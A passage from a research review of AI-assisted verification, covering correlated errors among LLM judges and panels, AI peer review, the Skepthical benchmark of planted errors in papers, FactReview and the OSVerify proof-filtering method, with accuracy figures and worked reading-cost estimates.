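Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in a much larger set of models. Across all pairs of 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. This matters for voting because a wrong answer is more likely to win when the wrong votes gather on it than when they scatter over several answers.

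Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues point to research that found similar internal representations in different models, which may be part of the reason. Another, simpler reason is probably that as models improve, they stop making careless mistakes, which vary from model to model, and the mistakes that remain are on questions that mislead nearly all of them. Errors in the answer key would have the same effect, since good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

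Kim and colleagues also used models to judge one another's answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. If an author drafts a proof with one model and checks it with another, the second model may likewise accept errors it would have made itself.

*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) reports juries that did worse than their best member. The judges rated how plausible an event is, such as a hockey player catching the ball on a soccer field. On 30 borderline items, a jury of five weaker judges was right 33% of the time, while its best member was right 47% of the time. A jury of six stronger judges also scored nine points below its best member. All 11 judges missed the same five items.

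Baghel and colleagues blame shared errors, and the correlation within the stronger group was high, at 0.49. But the weaker judges were each right less than half the time, and voting among such judges can lower accuracy even if their errors are independent. The 11 judges also came from only six models, most run both with and without extended reasoning, so some overlap in their errors was to be expected. The study suggests that juries can backfire on hard cases, but 30 items are too few to measure well how often they do.

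### AI reviews that agree too much

Written reviews also vary too little. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions, including 15,899 that a detector had labelled as fully AI-written. They represented each review's wording and content as a list of numbers and measured how close the lists were. Reviews of different papers were only slightly more alike if AI had written them (0.486 compared with 0.467).

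The difference was larger in a controlled test, where GPT-5.1 and Claude reviewed 60 of the papers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, 8.7% higher than the 0.811 for human reviews. The gap became clearer when the researchers compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries don't fully explain it. Stock phrasing accounted for some of the similarity. Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

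Two reviewers who find the same real flaw ought to agree, so similarity alone doesn't show that the AI reviewers were wrong. The scores are more worrying, because AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores are noisy, which would lower the second figure however good the AI reviewers were, so the contrast probably overstates the problem. If human scores are the standard, the AI reviewers also erred in the same direction. GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1, while human scores averaged 4.3. Averaging the scores of several generous reviewers doesn't remove this bias.

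### What panels still offer

Comparing a panel with its best judge is a demanding test, because one needs the right answers to know which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A panel is therefore a reasonable safeguard for someone who can't test the judges first.

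A panel with few effective votes can still beat every member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts checked product information for online shops. It was worth about 2.6 effective votes, yet it was more accurate than any single judge in it. Model family did matter in that case, with an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Other panels gain almost nothing. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of smaller models as judges, the best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. Panels that debated did worse than their strongest member.

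Choosing members for more than their accuracy can help a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with less accurate models whose errors overlapped less with the rest. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that groups of three different models were less biased when their prompts and rating scales could also differ.

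Methods that model the correlation directly can recover more of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli cites CARE, whose developers report up to 25% less error in the combined verdict. A 25% reduction would lower the MNLI panel's error rate from 28% to 21%, compared with 6% if the judges had been independent.

### Panels that grade proofs

Kohli's result may not carry over to proofs, because the models labelled pairs of sentences with a single word and are now well behind the best. A long proof gives each model many chances to overlook something at random, which should make errors less correlated. But models that learned from the same textbooks may all accept the same false lemma. Longer reasoning might not prevent such shared errors, since Kohli found that asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors (φ) from 0.391 to 0.456.

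*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) had three inexpensive open models grade 1,000 attempted proofs of olympiad problems, each with a correct solution for comparison. Human experts had passed 341 of the proofs and failed 659. The error rates below follow from Grayzel's precision and recall figures.

| Grader | Agrees with humans | False acceptance | False rejection |
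|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 28% | 5% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 16% | 9% |
| Pass only if all three pass | 87.9% | 7% | 22% |

The majority vote did slightly worse than DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone. Requiring all three to pass a proof did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. That rule mainly let through fewer flawed proofs but rejected more valid ones (more than a fifth of them). About one in seven of the proofs it passed was still flawed.

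Grayzel doesn't report how correlated the errors were, but the counts allow an estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly passed about 63 of the 659 flawed proofs and GPT-OSS-120B about 120. If their errors were independent, they would have had about 11 of these errors in common. They had 46 in common, which gives a φ of about 0.46. A similar calculation for the valid proofs they rejected gives about 0.45. Both figures are higher than Kohli's average for language inference, and with a φ of 0.46 even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.2 independent votes.

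This estimate comes from a single pair of models, and some of the overlap is due to the marking scale. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and a proof needed 6 to pass. Of the 45 flawed proofs that all three judges passed, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5, which the judges had to round up or down. Many of the shared errors were therefore borderline cases. Unlike referees, the judges had a correct solution to work from.

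Grayzel's second test supports using panels as a safeguard against picking the wrong judge. On 435 proofs from another benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from best of the three judges to worst, while Gemma-4-31B rose from worst to best. The majority vote beat all three on this test.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one model makes its verdicts on proofs only slightly more accurate. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a majority of five runs was 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points more accurate than a single run for the 11 models tested. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 passed seven of 48 attempts at two hard olympiad problems, although all 48 contained critical errors. Neither taking the majority of five judgements nor including a correct solution in the prompt fixed this.

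The results are much better when the judges have to locate errors. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models look for the wrong steps in 200 solutions to competition problems. Each juror listed errors on its own, then debated the lists with the other jurors under a moderator, another model that saw the debate but not the solution. The score, balanced F1, combines the share of wrong steps a jury flags with the share of sound steps it leaves alone. Two juries of five open models scored 80.8 and 80.2, respectively 15.4 and 10.8 points above their best members.

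A majority vote on the same lists did far worse. It found 38–63% of the wrong steps, because it kept an error only if most jurors had flagged the same step. Pooling all the lists gave most of the benefit of debate. So the jurors often found different errors, and the vote discarded many of them.

It is less clear that the jurors had to be different models. Three runs of GPT-OSS-120B that debated one another scored 82.3, as high as the mixed juries, so much of the gain seems to come from catching errors that a single run misses by chance. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone and 84.4 in a jury with four strong but weaker models, a difference well within the margin of error. Varying the instructions may be a cheaper way to add variety. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that a set of prompts, each aimed at a known weakness of small models, brought Qwen3.5-35B to the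 level of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Different models do sometimes catch different errors. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a proof about dual graphs that relied on the graph being connected but never stated that assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 praised the proof's structure and gave it 0.9 out of 1, while GPT-5.2 Pro identified the missing assumption. A majority vote of two judges like Claude and one like GPT-5.2 Pro would have passed the proof, whereas a referee who read every objection would have seen the flaw.

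Anyone who reads every objection must also deal with every model's false alarms, and another vote among models is a poor way to separate these from real problems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether problems reported in unaltered papers were real. Each judge had the full paper, but the correlations between their verdicts were only about 0.3 to 0.6.

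## Reviewers that run code, algebra and citation checks: the Skepthical benchmark

A calculation or a look at the source can settle some questions about a paper without a vote. Python can add up the column of a table, and a computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas by exact rules) can test whether two expressions are equal. Skepthical is an AI reviewer that runs such checks on every paper. Its developers tested it against eleven other reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, and the results allow a fairly direct estimate of how much the tools add.

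### Four audits of one paper

Skepthical runs four modules on a paper in parallel. In the mathematics module, Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the paper's central equations, derivations, limits and inequalities, with a plan for testing each, and must give a reason for each numbered equation it omits. Claude Opus 4.7 then checks that the test code matches the equation as printed. If the paper states an equation without deriving it, Claude also compares it with the standard form, because a derivation can be consistent and still start from a wrong formula. The Wolfram Engine, a computer algebra system, tests equalities and limits, and evaluates formulas at ten random points. Another program checks the units. Claude combines the results into a verdict of pass, fail or uncertain.

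In the numerics module, two models separately list numbers to check, each with a quotation from the paper. A program keeps only the numbers that both models listed. A third model, which sees only the quotation, must then find the same number in it. This keeps out invented numbers, but it also drops real numbers that only one model listed. Python then runs eleven fixed arithmetic checks, such as whether percentages add up to 100. Another model reads the whole paper for inconsistencies that these checks can't find.

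To check citations, GPT-5.1 picks up to ten important claims that rest on a reference, then up to three more that look suspicious. Skepthical downloads the cited papers, and Gemini judges from each paper alone whether it supports the claim. In the general module, which uses no such tools, Claude and Gemini each work through a checklist, GPT-5.1 merges their reports, and GPT-5.4 reads the paper under review without a checklist. A full review takes about 24 minutes and costs $2.41.

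### One flipped sign

One of the test papers is about the core-Sérsic model, which describes how a galaxy's brightness falls with distance R from its centre. In the model's simplest version, the brightness beyond a "break radius" R_b is

I_b exp[−b(R/R_e)^(1/m) + b(R_b/R_e)^(1/m)]

Here I_b is the brightness at the break radius R_b, R_e is a reference radius, and b and m set the shape of the curve. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which planted the errors in the astrophysics papers, changed the plus sign to a minus. In the original, the two terms cancel at R = R_b, so the formula correctly gives I_b. After the change, it gives I_b exp[−2b(R_b/R_e)^(1/m)]. If b(R_b/R_e)^(1/m) equals 1, the result is 14% of the correct value.

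To catch this error, Skepthical's extractor has to list the formula and plan to test it as a limit of the general core-Sérsic formula, which the paper also gives. The transcription check then has to ensure that the code keeps the wrong minus sign, since a model that knows the formula might silently correct it. The Wolfram Engine would compute the limit, get a plus sign and refute the equation. The unit check would find nothing, because both terms are pure numbers whatever their signs. If the extractor listed the formula only as a definition, the module would depend on Claude's knowledge of the standard form. A model therefore has to choose the right statement and the right test before the algebra can help.

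Many mathematical claims contain nothing for a computer algebra system to compute. For example, a proof that an algorithm or object exists may consist mostly of verbal argument. Algebra also can't distinguish statements that differ only in the order of their quantifiers. "For every input there is a bound" is weaker than "one bound works for every input", but the formulas in the two statements can be identical. Checking the algebra also doesn't show that a proof has misapplied a lemma, since every equation can still be correct.

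Computation can still refute a general claim by finding a counterexample. In *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a talk on AI audits of 50 optimization papers, Udell (2026) describes a theorem whose conclusion becomes 0 ≥ 2 in a three-variable example. Experts have not yet ruled on the 1,105 possible problems the audits reported. A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove the theorem, and only a full proof check, such as Lean's, covers every step.

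### 357 planted errors

The benchmark uses 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July. All are at most 20 pages long and newer than the tested models' training data. Each reviewer read a clean version of each paper and three altered versions, each with four errors: one in the citations, one in the numbers, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between sections. Each type of error was subtle in one altered version, clear in another and blatant in the third. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors instead of 360.

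GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with nearly 6,000 words of instructions adapted from Skepthical's own. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, received the same two prompts but could also run Python and the Wolfram Engine and download papers. The other reviewers were Skepthical, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer (for astrophysics papers only) and two small open models trained for reviewing, which found less than 3% of the errors.

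The table gives detection rates in per cent, with astrophysics first and machine learning second.

| Reviewer | All errors | Mathematics | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6 / 76.7 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 46.7 / 53.3 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3 / 81.1 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 18.2 / 57.8 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5 / 63.9 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 22.2 / 28.9 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0 / 73.3 | 71.4 / 71.1 | 26.7 / 60.0 |
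| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8 / 34.4 | 19.0 / 24.4 | 8.9 / 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3 / 72.2 | 55.0 / 77.8 | 20.9 / 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7 / 43.9 | 32.5 / 40.0 | 9.3 / 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3 / 51.1 | 45.2 / 62.2 | 11.1 / 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9 / 11.1 | 2.4 / 11.1 | 4.4 / 0.0 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7 / – | 50.0 / – | 8.9 / – |

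Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 in astrophysics is too large to put down to chance, but its deficit in machine learning could be chance. However, the long prompt wasn't the best one for GPT-5.5 in astrophysics. With a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error and gave examples, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, about the same as Skepthical, and more than 90% of the mathematical errors in both fields. But false alarms made up 17% of its reports on the clean copies in astrophysics and 21% in machine learning, compared with 3% and 4% of Skepthical's. So Skepthical's main advantage over a well-instructed single model is that fewer of its reports are wrong, and it costs about four times as much as a single call with the long prompt.

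### Why the model mattered more than the tools

With the one-sentence prompt, the best and worst of the three models were about 50 points apart in both fields. Most of the gap came from mathematics and numbers. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 74% of the mathematical errors and Gemini found 2%.

Much of this difference comes from whether the models check equations without being told to, as GPT-5.5 did. With the 471-word prompt, Gemini's detection of mathematical errors rose from 2% to 40% in astrophysics and from 11% to 80% in machine learning. But even with that prompt, the best and worst models were 24 points apart in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning.

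Claude Opus 4.7 is the cleanest test of tools because it ran both alone and inside Claude Code. In astrophysics, with the long prompt, the tools raised its detection of mathematical errors from 55% to 71% and of numerical errors from 79% to 91%. They made no significant difference in machine learning, where the typical paper had five displayed equations, compared with twelve in astrophysics.

With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code did worse than the same model without tools. The logs of the astrophysics runs show that it read each PDF and answered without writing any scripts. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 Python scripts but never downloaded a cited paper or ran the Wolfram Engine, which the prompt encouraged it to use.

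Skepthical has to download the cited papers. In astrophysics it found 47% of the citation errors, while no other reviewer found more than 27%, but it had no such advantage in machine learning. Knowledge of the field was enough to spot 14 of the 45 citation errors there, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The models' knowledge of the machine-learning literature also seems to be better. Retrieval therefore matters most for less familiar sources, and it would probably also help with checking a proof that relies on a lemma from an obscure paper.

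Computer algebra contributed less than Skepthical's mathematics score suggests. The developers had Claude trace the astrophysics detections to the modules that made them. The mathematics module had found only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical's reviews identified. The general module, in which models simply read the paper, accounted for most of the rest. The numerics module found 27 of 36 errors in its category, and the citation module found 11 of 21. Both missed errors mainly because they never selected the faulty claim for checking. The developers argue that a detection by a deterministic tool is more valuable than a model's opinion because anyone can inspect the check, but that applies to only a minority of the mathematical detections.

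Skepthical and Claude Code with the long prompt tended to find different errors. In astrophysics, their detections of numerical and citation errors were almost uncorrelated. If these detections were fully independent, the two reviewers together would catch about 98% of the numerical errors and 61% of the citation errors.

### Subtle and blatant errors

The best reviewers found 57–73% of the subtle errors. Averaged over all models except the two small open ones, the reviewers detected 47% of subtle, 40% of clear and 59% of blatant mathematical errors in astrophysics. In machine learning, detection of mathematical errors rose steadily, from 55% for subtle errors to 64% for blatant ones. Detection of citation errors in machine learning rose much more steeply, from 22% to 52%.

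The shallow rise in mathematics may be due to how the benchmark defines severity. A subtle mathematical error is a small edit to a formula, such as a flipped sign, a changed coefficient or a shifted limit of a sum, and a competent check of the formula can catch a small edit as easily as a larger one. The benchmark's mathematical errors are all edits to formulas, so the 57–73% is little evidence of how often missing hypotheses or misapplied lemmas would be caught.

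### False alarms in mathematics

The developers measured false alarms by counting the reports on clean copies that adjudicators judged clearly false. Most reviewers stayed below 10%, but mathematical reports were less reliable. Among the leading models and the systems built on them, 30% of mathematical reports in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of reports about general issues. Mathematical reports made up half of all false alarms in both fields.

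This is probably partly because a mathematical complaint such as "this sign is wrong" is definite enough to refute, while a complaint that the discussion overstates the result is rarely clearly false. A model can also misread an exponent in a PDF or overlook a convention defined several pages earlier.

Misreading was a problem in a much larger trial too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference used an AI system with a Python interpreter and web search to review all 22,977 papers in full review. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also more likely to contain them. In written comments, respondents mentioned misread equations and tables. Of the reviewers and chairs who responded, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch,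 and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

Another weakness is that the Skepthical benchmark uses Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge mathematical complaints. Complaints that came from that module have already passed the same kind of test once, which probably makes Skepthical's false alarm rate look lower than it is. The module is also a poor judge of complaints about quantifiers or lemmas, for the reasons given above.

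### How good is the benchmark?

Language models planted all the errors. A program then checked that each edit had changed the text and that the text still compiled, but not that the new text was wrong. One supposed citation error only deleted "Schechter-like" from the phrase "the Schechter-like parametric model introduced in" a cited paper. The shortened sentence is vaguer but still true, so a reviewer that ignores it has hardly missed an error. Other edits did introduce errors, but ones few referees would care about, such as "affect" for "effect".

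Scores also depend on which model plants the errors. For *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight models plant eight types of error in papers from three machine-learning conferences, with more than ten valid errors per paper. In a single pass over the papers from one conference, GPT-5 found 72% of the errors planted by GPT-5 but only 37% of those planted by GLM-4.6. In the Skepthical benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 altered the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the machine-learning papers, so some of the difference in scores between the two fields may come from the change of model.

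A reviewer can even learn a benchmark's particular kind of error. Tu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on planted errors. It then found 57% of the errors planted in papers from a conference it hadn't trained on, but only 2–3% of the errors in the Skepthical benchmark. The first test was easier because it gave Qwen3-14B one section at a time, with about one error in each. But the models that planted most of those errors had also planted errors in the training set, so Qwen3-14B had probably learned what their edits look like.

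More thorough reading helped on PaperAudit-Bench. When GPT-5 planned its own checks and assigned them to specialist agents, it found 81% of the errors, compared with 68% in a single pass on the same papers. It still missed more than a third of the overstated claims, which often don't contradict anything else in the paper.

In the Skepthical benchmark, a majority vote among models from three companies decided whether each review had found each planted error. The models were unanimous 93.5% of the time and didn't favour reviewers built on models from their own company. But removing the Google model and counting ties as misses shrinks Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 in astrophysics from 9.3 points to 2.6.

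The human check covered a single astrophysics paper. One of the benchmark's designers judged 132 of the panel's cases without seeing its verdicts and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the designer rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high. Nobody checked the false alarm verdicts this way, though the judges' errors and disagreements matter more there because there is no answer key.

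### Running the authors' code

Skepthical recomputes numbers printed in a paper but doesn't rerun the paper's experiments. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reviewer that reruns them when it can, searches the literature, reworks derivations and compares the paper with its code. In a test on 300 papers, this reviewer marked 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 29.6% for a single model call. The comparison somewhat favours FactReview, because its own software drafted the list of claims, which human annotators then corrected.

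Much of FactReview's advantage comes from having a program, rather than a model, decide whether a claim counts as supported. The model judges each piece of evidence, and the program then applies fixed rules to reach the verdict. When Yue and colleagues let the model apply the same rules itself, the share of bad claims marked as supported rose to 12.4%. Of the checks, the literature search mattered most, and removing it lowered the share of problems FactReview found by 14.6 percentage points.

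Running code was useful but often impossible. Of the 28 papers with code, 14 had code that completed at least one experiment after repairs, and only 8 had code that produced evidence relevant to a claim. One paper claimed that its program generates 3D city scenes from written instructions, and a single model call had marked this claim as supported. FactReview ran the program with "university campus" and then "industrial district", and found that it passed the same description to the part that draws the scene both times.

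### Does passing the checks mean the science is sound?

A paper's conclusion can be false even if its code reproduces every number. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to using machine-detectable signals to rank or reject research. She separates basic integrity checks, such as whether the citations exist and the code reproduces the results, from attempts to measure scientific value. Those attempts include checking whether researchers published their analysis plan in advance, or whether a result survives many variations of the analysis.

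Such signals can mislead in both directions. If a model's test data leaked into its training data, the model may beat its rivals every time anyone repeats the experiment, so a false claim replicates. A real improvement may fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small to show it reliably. Hullman also expects authors to focus on whatever the reviewers measure and neglect things that are harder to measure, such as better theory.

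The usual reply is that a check can be useful without measuring quality, if it screens for something every sound paper needs. Hullman accepts this for basic integrity checks, which she describes as necessary but insufficient. Udell similarly advises, "Check what is checkable; do not automate taste". Some evidence supports this distinction. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents working on open research problems, compared automated checks with expert opinion. The checks agreed with the experts in all 41 judgements of whether a submission had met its assigned research direction, but in about 69% of judgements of quality and impact.

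For theoretical papers, this defence works only if the condition is necessary and the check is reliable. A wrong sign in a displayed formula may be a typo that the proof never uses, and many of the mathematical complaints in the Skepthical benchmark were false. Such a complaint justifies checking the equation, but not rejecting the paper. A clean result is even weaker evidence, because a proof can pass every algebra check and still rest on a lemma that doesn't apply. Leaving the decision to a human doesn't fully solve this. Hullman points to studies in which people relied too much on AI output, especially when they lacked the time or expertise to check it. A referee who sees that the software found no mathematical errors may skip the steps it couldn't test.

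## Proposing errors and testing each one: OSVerify

A list of possible errors is of little use unless someone can tell the real ones from the false alarms. OSVerify, a program from Stanford University, uses one set of model calls to search a proof for possible errors and another to test them one at a time. Nie, Ye and colleagues designed it for situations in which AI produces far more proofs than experts can read (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, 2026).

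### Why a named error is easier to judge

To find an error, a reviewer has to search a whole proof without knowing what to look for. Judging whether one proposed error is real is a narrower task. For example, one AI-written solution to a competition problem concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It claims that every cut must therefore run all the way across the large rectangle. The experts who first marked the solution passed it.

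Someone who only has to decide whether that claim is true can try small cases. One such case is a square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut in half vertically. The square's centre is a corner of both lower rectangles but lies on the side of the upper one. No three rectangles share a corner, so the claim is false. Nie and colleagues found this counterexample when they rechecked the benchmark's labels, and changed the solution's label to invalid.

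They also tested the idea on research-level proofs with the open model gpt-oss-120b. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged individual proposed errors. The two scores cover different sets of items, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were real. The second score also leaves out errors that were never proposed. The gap supports the idea, but it doesn't measure how much a complete reviewer would gain.

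### From a proof to a verdict

OSVerify first has a model split the proof into two consecutive parts at a natural boundary. It then keeps splitting each part until the model judges it too small to split or the program reaches a set depth. The main tests used a depth of two, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, its two parts and their four sub-parts.

A model call, the proposer, then looks for errors in each piece. It always receives the problem and the complete proof as well, because a step can look wrong when the assumption that justifies it is on another page. For each error, it must quote the passage, explain what is wrong and say how this damages the result. When it checks the whole proof, it also looks for missing work, such as a missing proof that no smaller value exists when the solution only gives an example of a small one. The program then merges identical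 reports.

Next, a validator receives one proposed error at a time, along with the problem and the full proof. It labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial" (serious enough to reject the proof). Its instructions are to restate the exact claim being challenged and to check that any counterexample satisfies all of the claim's assumptions.

The validator judges each proposed error 16 times, and the error's score is the share of "substantial" votes. The proof's score is the highest score among its errors, since one fatal error invalidates a proof. Suppose a proof has four proposed errors, which receive 0, 2, 5 and 14 "substantial" votes. The proof's score is then 14 out of 16. The program rejects the proof if the threshold is 12 votes and passes it if the threshold is 15.

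Taking the maximum makes false alarms add up, as they do over repeated passes, so the program is more likely to reject a valid proof that receives more wrong objections. Repeated validation removes only the validator's random mistakes.

The verdict also depends on what counts as substantial. Under the instructions for competition problems, a missing nontrivial argument is grounds for rejection. For research problems, an expert's sketch is acceptable. A missing lemma counts as minor if the proof states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, so a research proof can pass with a lemma that nobody has proved.

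### How much an expert still has to read

Nie and colleagues want to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting at most a small share of the valid ones, such as 5%. They reason that valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so losing one does more harm than passing a wrong proof to an expert, who loses some time reading it.

That reading time can be calculated. Suppose that a model writes N candidate proofs, and a share p of them are valid. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects, or one minus the false acceptance rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of valid proofs that it rejects, which is the false rejection rate. The filter then passes:

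- Np(1 − FNR) valid proofs
- N(1 − p)(1 − TNR) invalid proofs

An expert reads both kinds. Dividing the total by the number of valid proofs gives the number of candidates the expert reads for each valid one:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 counts the valid proof, and the fraction is the number of invalid proofs the filter accepts for each valid one. If 1% of candidates are valid and the filter wrongly rejects 5% of those, the fraction is about 104 × (1 − TNR). On the research-level test, plain voting by gpt-oss-120b rejected 35.9% of the invalid proofs, and OSVerify rejected 58.0%. At those rates, the expert would read about 68 candidates per valid proof with voting and about 45 with OSVerify, compared with 100 without a filter.

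This reduction is useful, but 44 of those 45 proofs are still invalid. The filter would have to reject about 99% of invalid proofs to leave two candidates per valid one. The reduction is also smaller when valid proofs are more common. If 10% of the candidates are valid, the same improvement cuts the reading from about seven candidates per valid proof to five.

### What the tests found

The tests used three sets of proofs. Putnam100 has 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Hard2Verify has 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. FirstProof-Eval has 94 solutions to research problems from the First Proof project, some written by people and some by AI. The table shows the share of invalid proofs each method rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. "Voting" means 16 separate verdicts on the whole proof, with the threshold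 chosen in the same way.

| Proofs and model | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Putnam100, GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Hard2Verify, GPT-5 mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| FirstProof-Eval, GPT-5 mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

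OSVerify did better than voting in every row, though by less than three points on Hard2Verify with GPT-5 mini. Nie and colleagues calculate that OSVerify reduces the number of invalid proofs an expert has to read by 46% on average, or by 57% with the trained validator.

More votes would not have closed the gap. When gpt-oss-120b gave 64 verdicts instead of 16, the share of invalid proofs it rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. These figures come from a single set of recorded verdicts, so they differ slightly from the averages in the table. Extra votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a proof, but they don't change that rate. If a model rejects a flawed proof 20% of the time and a valid but unusual one 30% of the time, adding votes won't correct their ranking.

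OSVerify plateaus too, but at a higher level, and most of the gain from splitting the proof comes by depth two. When each method used about 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per solution on Putnam100, voting rejected 41% of the invalid proofs, OSVerify 86% and the trained version 95%.

The researchers trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors from other competition solutions, rewarding it when its label was right. Errors proposed against valid solutions counted as wrong objections. For invalid solutions, an untrained validator that could see a reference answer decided which errors were substantial. Training helped most on Putnam100, but that result may overstate the improvement. All the valid solutions in Putnam100 are official, and AI models wrote all the invalid ones. Most of the training examples also came from Putnam solutions, so the validator may have partly learned to recognise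 the style of an official solution.

On Hard2Verify, training didn't help. The untrained validator already confirmed an error in nearly every invalid solution where the proposer had found one. The remaining misses were errors that the proposer never listed, so a better validator couldn't catch them.

The newest models might solve the problems themselves, so the researchers chose older, weaker ones to imitate research that is too hard for a model to do. Both models also came out before the Hard2Verify and First Proof problems were published, so they can't have seen the answers in training. But the tests don't show how much OSVerify adds to a leading model, which may already catch many of these errors in one reading.

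### Choosing the threshold in advance

The researchers chose the table's thresholds using the same proofs they then scored. In practice, nobody knows which new proofs are valid, so the threshold has to come from other proofs. The test sets are also small. Putnam100 has 50 valid proofs, Hard2Verify has 37 and FirstProof-Eval has 35. A 5% limit on false rejections allows only two in Putnam100 and one in each of the others, so a single proof can change the threshold.

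In an appendix, Nie and colleagues set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, so that they could be at least 90% confident that the actual false rejection rate would stay within the limit. With a 5% limit, the filter may reject at most one of the 100 solutions.

| Limit on false rejection | Method | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Voting | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
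| 5% | OSVerify | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 (77.6%) |
| 10% | Voting | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 (29.3%) |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 (81.0%) |

Voting could not reject any proof at the 5% limit. At least two of the 100 valid solutions had been rejected in all 16 votes, so the threshold had to be set above 16. OSVerify did about as well as in the main test, which is good evidence that its advantage there didn't come from choosing the threshold afterwards.

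The same check would be harder for research mathematics. The procedure needs at least 45 valid proofs to set a threshold that guarantees a 5% limit with 90% confidence, even if the filter rejects none of them, and FirstProof-Eval has only 35. The proofs used to set the threshold also have to resemble the new ones, and official solutions to competition problems are a poor guide to how a validator will treat a 40-page AI-written manuscript.

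### Mistakes in new research papers

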